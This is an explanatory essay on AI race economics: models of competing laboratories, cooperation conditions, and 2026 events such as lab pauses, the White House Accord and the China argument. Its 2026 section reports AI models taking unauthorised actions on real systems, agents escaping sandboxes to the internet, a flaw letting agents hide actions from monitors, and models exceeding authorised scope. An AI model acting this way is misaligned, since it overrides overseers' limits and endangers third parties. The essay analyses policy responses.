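- *r* is the discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent a month. It represents the gain from collecting profits a month earlier. The formula multiplies it by *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed creates, which is the hazard externality.
- κ measures how much a head start helps a laboratory win the market. Gan uses 0.075 a month, at which a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.
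- *N* − 1 is the number of rivals from whom a laboratory could take the prize.
- Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The winner gets Π, and every laboratory keeps *B* if there is no catastrophe. Gan sets Π at three times *B*.

With three laboratories, the prize's share is 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5 and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 per cent. A laboratory therefore refuses a month's delay unless the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083.

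| Laboratories | *Nr* | Effect of competing for the prize | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

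The common rule sets one pace for every laboratory, chosen to maximise their combined value. Because no laboratory can get ahead and the combined value includes the whole hazard, only *r* remains. A fifth laboratory would not change the risk, because four already spend 95 per cent of their computing on capability and the model reserves the rest for safety.

The 75 per cent risk for three laboratories is an input taken from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan also assumed that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing on capability, and chose κ to produce that share. The model therefore shows only how far the risk would move from 75 per cent if one laboratory left (to 53 per cent) or joined (to 81 per cent), and none of these figures is a forecast. Other changes matter as much as the number of laboratories. If a head start were half as decisive, the risk with three laboratories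 would be 49 per cent, slightly below the original 53 per cent for two.

If the starting risk is assumed to be 25 per cent, the three-laboratory hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month and the risk under a common rule falls to 3.8 per cent. Gan's study is also an unreviewed working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output.

### What could reverse the effect

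In Gan's main calculation, adding a laboratory doesn't raise the industry's total hazard unless the laboratories change their pace. If every laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the hurdle is about 7.5 per cent with two laboratories, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so each laboratory races less hard once there are more than three. With many rivals, it has little chance of winning the prize and cares more about protecting its existing business.

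This reverses the effect on each laboratory's speed, but in Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, the total risk still rises with each one added, because there are more laboratories that could cause a catastrophe.

Immediate publication has a stronger effect. If every laboratory published its capability research as soon as it was done, none could get ahead of the others. Each laboratory's work would also move every rival closer to danger, so each would have to count the whole hazard. Gan finds that laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it, however many there were. The risk would fall to 6 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if the contest were removed but each laboratory still counted only its own share of the hazard.

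In practice, publication comes with a delay. AISI found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking ability. With κ at 0.075, a four-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 1.35, and a seven-month one by 1.69, so publication at that speed would remove only part of the contest. Laboratories may also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever the others publish. Gan's hazard covers loss of control but not misuse, so the result doesn't count the danger of giving attackers better tools.

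The number of laboratories also affects how rivals respond when one laboratory slows down alone. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if Π/*B*, the ratio of the prize to the value each laboratory would keep anyway, is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of laboratories. They speed up if the ratio is smaller. The threshold is 0 for two laboratories, so the rival always slows down too, but it rises to 3 for three laboratories and 8 for four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that rivals follow a cautious firm may therefore apply less well to an industry with many firms.

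Even when rivals do slow down, one laboratory can't achieve much alone. If one of Gan's three laboratories adopted the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of their computing that they use for capability from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule.

### When two firms can hold back

In a report with its own model of the race, RAND suggests that incentives will favour speed until there are ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that two profit-seeking firms can sometimes restrain themselves without government help.

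In their model, both firms can change speed at any time, and safety research advances at a constant fraction, *g*, of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's advances.

Suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 a year, and safety research moves at half of top speed. If both firms slow to that pace, each gives up profit growth of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety research, and their behaviour depends on how that rate compares with 0.1 and 0.3.

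| Hazard rate when a firm is ahead of safety research | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | They cannot keep to the safe pace |
| Between 10% and 30% | They may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 30% | Holding back is stable, and endless racing is not |

Greater danger encourages restraint here because the firm in front determines the hazard and can lower it by waiting. In the example with five firms, the size of the catastrophe made no difference because one firm's withdrawal didn't change the chance of catastrophe.

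A hazard can be too low to make the firms hold back and still be very dangerous. If both raced at a hazard rate of 8 per cent a year, their chance of avoiding disaster for ten years would be 45 per cent. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less by going no faster than the research.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm sees its rival's work only when the rival releases a product, the rival can race in secret and build a lasting lead before the firm responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 25 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that restraint can survive a detection delay of about eight months when the hazard rate is 12 per cent a year, and more than three and a half years when it is 20 per cent. Outside evaluators who track models before release could therefore help both firms hold back.

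This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the danger, because the two models make different assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once and can't respond afterwards, so information only reveals how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and each holds back partly because it knows the other would notice and retaliate. Information about who is ahead can therefore do harm where nobody can respond to cheating, while monitoring can make an agreement possible. Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, so their results do not show whether adding a third would end that restraint.

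### An experiment with pairs of players

People may not behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online to play companies developing a technology. Each participant raced against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

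The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they tied. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Even when the maximum risk of a setback was at its highest, choosing Unsafe once could raise a player's expected score considerably. Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, two players who always chose Safe would draw and earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the race by half a step, with a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and could expect 99 points.

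The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Participants with a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those with a maximum of 60 per cent, and a separate test of how willing people were to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

The clearest other pattern was that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 to 1.9. Participants' own previous choice was a poor predictor of their next one.

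The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent in one analysis (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out the participant's first move, the reduction was about 21 per cent and was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.113).

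These patterns come from an exploratory analysis and still need to be confirmed in a new experiment. They also don't prove cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether a third would have made anyone less careful. It left out the hazard externality, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

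If developers do copy one another's risky choices, however, adding more developers would increase the danger even if the newcomers were no more reckless than the rest. With five developers instead of two, there are more who might take the first risk and more who might follow.

### Liability, reputation and customers

In race models, safety usually takes resources and benefits the developer only by preventing disaster. In practice, safer developers can also attract more customers and face less liability in court.

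Liability can change a firm's decision to race when a shared loss cannot. In the five-firm example, racing was worth 8 more than staying out. If the firm that caused a catastrophe also had to pay 100 in damages, a winning firm would expect to pay 60, reducing the expected value of its prize from 40 to −20. Racing would then be worth 4 less than staying out, so the firm would withdraw.

But no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that ended civilisation, and a firm can't pay more than it owns. Liability therefore works better against smaller disasters, unless governments make firms pay for insurance in advance. Liability also depends on tracing the harm. Bengio and colleagues write that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. More developers could make tracing harder, for instance if several had modified the same open-weight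 model before someone misused it.

A bad reputation should hurt a developer more when customers have alternatives. OpenAI, which had several competitors, withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days. A monopolist could have taken longer without losing many users. Companies can also share a reputation, as when China suspended authorisations for all robotaxis after one company's cars failed in Wuhan. Each company then bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness, as with the hazard externality.

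Some safety work also helps sales, since businesses will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete their files. Suppose, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that the extra customers and money from safer products let a developer recover a quarter of the speed it loses to precautions. The leader in the earlier example could then raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.8 without being overtaken, and the risk of disaster would fall from 40 to 20 per cent.

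Competition encourages this kind of safety only where customers can see it and benefit from it. It gives developers little reason to look for very rare failures, or to protect people who never bought the product. Customers may even prefer a less safe product, as some ChatGPT users preferred flattery. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the type of harm, so competition could make a developer more careful about everyday faults but less careful about catastrophic ones.

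### One developer with all the power

Merging AI developers might reduce any carelessness caused by competition, but it could also leave one company or government in sole control of the most capable AI. That company or government could use the AI to entrench its own power, and nobody else would have a comparable system with which to resist. Race models that measure only the risk of an accident omit this danger.

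Suppose a single developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and, if it avoids one, a 20 per cent chance of seizing power. The chance of a bad outcome is 24 per cent. With three developers, racing might raise the chance of disaster to 15 per cent but lower the chance that one of them seizes power to 2 per cent, for a total of 17 per cent, which makes three developers the better choice. If racing instead raised the chance of disaster to 25 per cent, the total would be 26.5 per cent and one developer would be better. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so a race model alone cannot determine the best number of developers. The example also leaves out the single point of failure that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

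Gan's model suggests that society could reduce the pressure to race without giving one developer all the power. A single laboratory and three laboratories under a common rule face the same hurdle, *r*, and the same risk, about 6 per cent. Merging three laboratories into two would leave the risk at 53 per cent. Binding all three to one pace would therefore prevent far more accidents than removing one of them, and would keep them independent.

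But someone would have to enforce the rule, and that body would gain power. Each laboratory would still benefit from speeding up in secret. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also break competition law, although Gan thinks authorities can distinguish standards for the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A rule that applied only at the frontier would partly address this concern, because smaller developers could keep catching up. But any that reached the frontier would have to accept the same limit, or the race would start again.

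## What rival laboratories did in 2026

Most race models predict that a developer will slow down alone only reluctantly, if at all, because its rivals would gain on it. In 2026, three leading American developers held something back. How far this counts against the models depends on what the developers gave up, for how long, and whether anyone joined them.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is much like Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

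In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose 1,171 signatories included employees of the leading companies, described the same intense pressure on every company not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but it committed no company to anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, added that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

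### What the developers paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work that summer, after their own models had gained access to other organisations' systems.

| Developer | What it held back | What prompted the pause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
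| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | The same | No end date given by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model that reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |

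OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the summer pauses: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The pauses were therefore partly due to a rule OpenAI had written in advance, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insists it was not simply reacting to the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the Astra delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

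Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported at the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on 28 August under stricter security. Six days later OpenAI released Astra, which came from its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The restarted run was for later versions. Within another week OpenAI revealed an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports.

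OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no total. It says monitoring the models' reasoning and actions takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored, so a rival with the same chips and no monitoring could do 1.2 times as much of that work. OpenAI requires this monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a two-week pause, the monitoring will use extra computing for as long as the policy lasts.

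Astra also behaved better than Sol in a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack. Both models faced very hard or impossible hacking tasks with the usual safeguards off. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for Astra's behaviour, so the pause may have contributed little to it.

The September pause was broader but shorter. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences, and that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used. METR and Redwood Research had separately found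 a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the 11 days OpenAI was paused, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google. Both companies had presumably done most of the training earlier, so the launches are weak evidence of whether they trained faster during the pause.

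At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release is better evidence of restraint than pausing training, because the release would have brought in revenue immediately. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its limits.

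### Restraint at Anthropic and Meta

In three incidents, Claude models reached real systems because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK's AISI. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the paused reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September. Pausing hacking tests by outside evaluators prevents accidents during the tests, but the evaluators then learn less about the models.

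Starting in early April, before any of this became public, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, displacing other work, including research, where necessary (Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*). Around the same time, it decided not to release Mythos generally. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that nothing in its pre-release audits had led it to expect misalignment this severe.

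Meta's case is harder to judge. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. In his account, each company can decide for itself when a model is ready, but in models of an AI race, competition distorts that decision.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

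In mid-September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

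He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
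3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the danger, though he was not asking anyone to halt training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" without naming a policy (Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. A rival matched a promise within days. Race models that assume no communication between developers leave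 out this kind of response. But admitting evaluators takes little time from research, and Gan finds that audits alone do not slow a race.

Some critics doubted that the companies should set the terms. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for pacing. A slowdown can help the leading company stay ahead. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of asking for rules in public while paying lobbyists to oppose them. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

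### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he signed a one-page agreement on safety controls with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the agreement's four layers of control: companies monitor their models for dangerous behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, outside auditors check it again, and an independent committee of the board reviews the results and ensures that problems are fixed.

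None of these layers limits how fast a company develops AI. The Accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light approach adopted as calls for regulation grew, so the companies may have signed partly to avoid a stricter law. Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI audits and would gain if auditors faced stricter requirements.

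At a meeting on 3 December, about two months after the signing, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to hold the first board review by the January date.

Other industries have tried regulating themselves, with mixed results. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares American programmes for chemical and nuclear companies. The nuclear programme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful penalties. The Accord has no such regulator, although the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is separately investigating several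 AI companies.

### Race or reputation

The pauses were short enough to be consistent with a race model. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days. By Gan's estimate of the value of a head start, gaining 25 days on OpenAI would improve a rival's odds against it by only about 6 per cent, even if OpenAI had stopped all work. Gan's common rule would add more than four years to the period of fast progress. What happened in 2026 therefore does not show whether a developer would accept a delay long enough to change the risk substantially.

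Yet OpenAI stopped alone twice and shelved a model it could have sold. One plausible explanation is that a visible incident exposes the company responsible to liability and loss of reputation, which simple race models leave out, and may also drive staff away. If these consequences restrained OpenAI and Anthropic, the restraint should be weak for dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

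- **A response to someone else's incident.** Amodei urged every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. A developer that stopped risky training without an incident of its own would be doing more than repairing its reputation. Meta's delay might qualify, depending on what Meta had found.
- **A pause that outlasts a lost lead.** A race model predicts that work will resume quickly once a rival moves ahead.
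- **Computing budgets.** If restraint is real, the share of computing that goes into capability research should fall for months. If a pause only rearranges the schedule, the share should soon recover and perhaps rise above its old level.
- **Release dates.** Evaluators inside a company could compare its plans before and after a pause to see whether the next model came later.

For now, the evidence favours a modest version of the second explanation. Incidents made developers spend more on security and stop some work for days or weeks. None of their public actions amounted to a lasting slowdown, and companies that never paused had no reason to say so.

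### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues set out when a developer should hold to a safe pace even though it could gain by cheating. Suppose two companies each choose whether to cooperate. For either company, let *a* be the value if both cooperate, *b* if only it does, *c* if only its rival does, and *d* if neither does. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

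*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 10, 0, 8 and 4, the company needs to be more than 67 per cent confident that its rival won't cheat. Raising *a* or *b* by 2, or lowering *c* or *d* by 2, cuts the required confidence to 50 per cent. But if *c* rises above 10, cheating is the better choice whatever the rival does.

| Condition | In the formula | How 2026 looked |
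|---|---|---|
| Trust | High *p* | OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, but the two had no agreement on speed to keep |
| Shared gains | High *a* | Both chief executives said they wanted slower progress |
| Low exposure | High *b* | A few weeks' delay cost little, while a year alone could cost the lead |
| Low advantage | Low *c* | Poor, since close rivals can win customers from a company that pauses |
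| Shared losses | Low *d* | Stronger after the summer's incidents, which brought scrutiny to several companies |

Trust was also low inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly".

The most serious obstacle to cooperation is the advantage a company can gain by cheating. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI were. The threat of retaliation helps, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but cooperation comes in degrees, and a company may be unsure whether a rival's new training run breaks an agreement. Embedded evaluators could settle some of those disputes.

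### The argument from China

The American government's main objection to slowing AI development is that China would not slow down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September. Anthropic has written that Chinese developers are not far behind in model intelligence and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and distillation alongside any slowdown, so that the United States keeps its lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

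This objection gets stronger as the delay gets longer. If China's best model is four months behind, as NIST estimated for GLM-5.3, a 25-day halt by every American developer would use up about a fifth of the lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is three to six times as long as the lead, and would erase it unless China slowed too or the controls lengthened the lag.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would not decide the race. It describes China's strategy as "fast follow", staying close behind American models while catching up in chips, and predicts that China will do best at applying AI. Slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they learn from American models and research. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the idea of a race itself and the export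 controls that the United States has based on it since 2022. China's state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a two-player model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake, which is what Bessent fears. The model suggests that the follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, and that cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. On this view, giving Beijing evidence about incidents could do more for a joint slowdown than export controls, but Amodei's essay gives much less space to sharing evidence than to the controls.

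Even two willing governments would have to check each other's compliance. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance. Governments could later count missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. Limits on chips or computing power would be easier to check than limits on the speed of progress, though Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around them.
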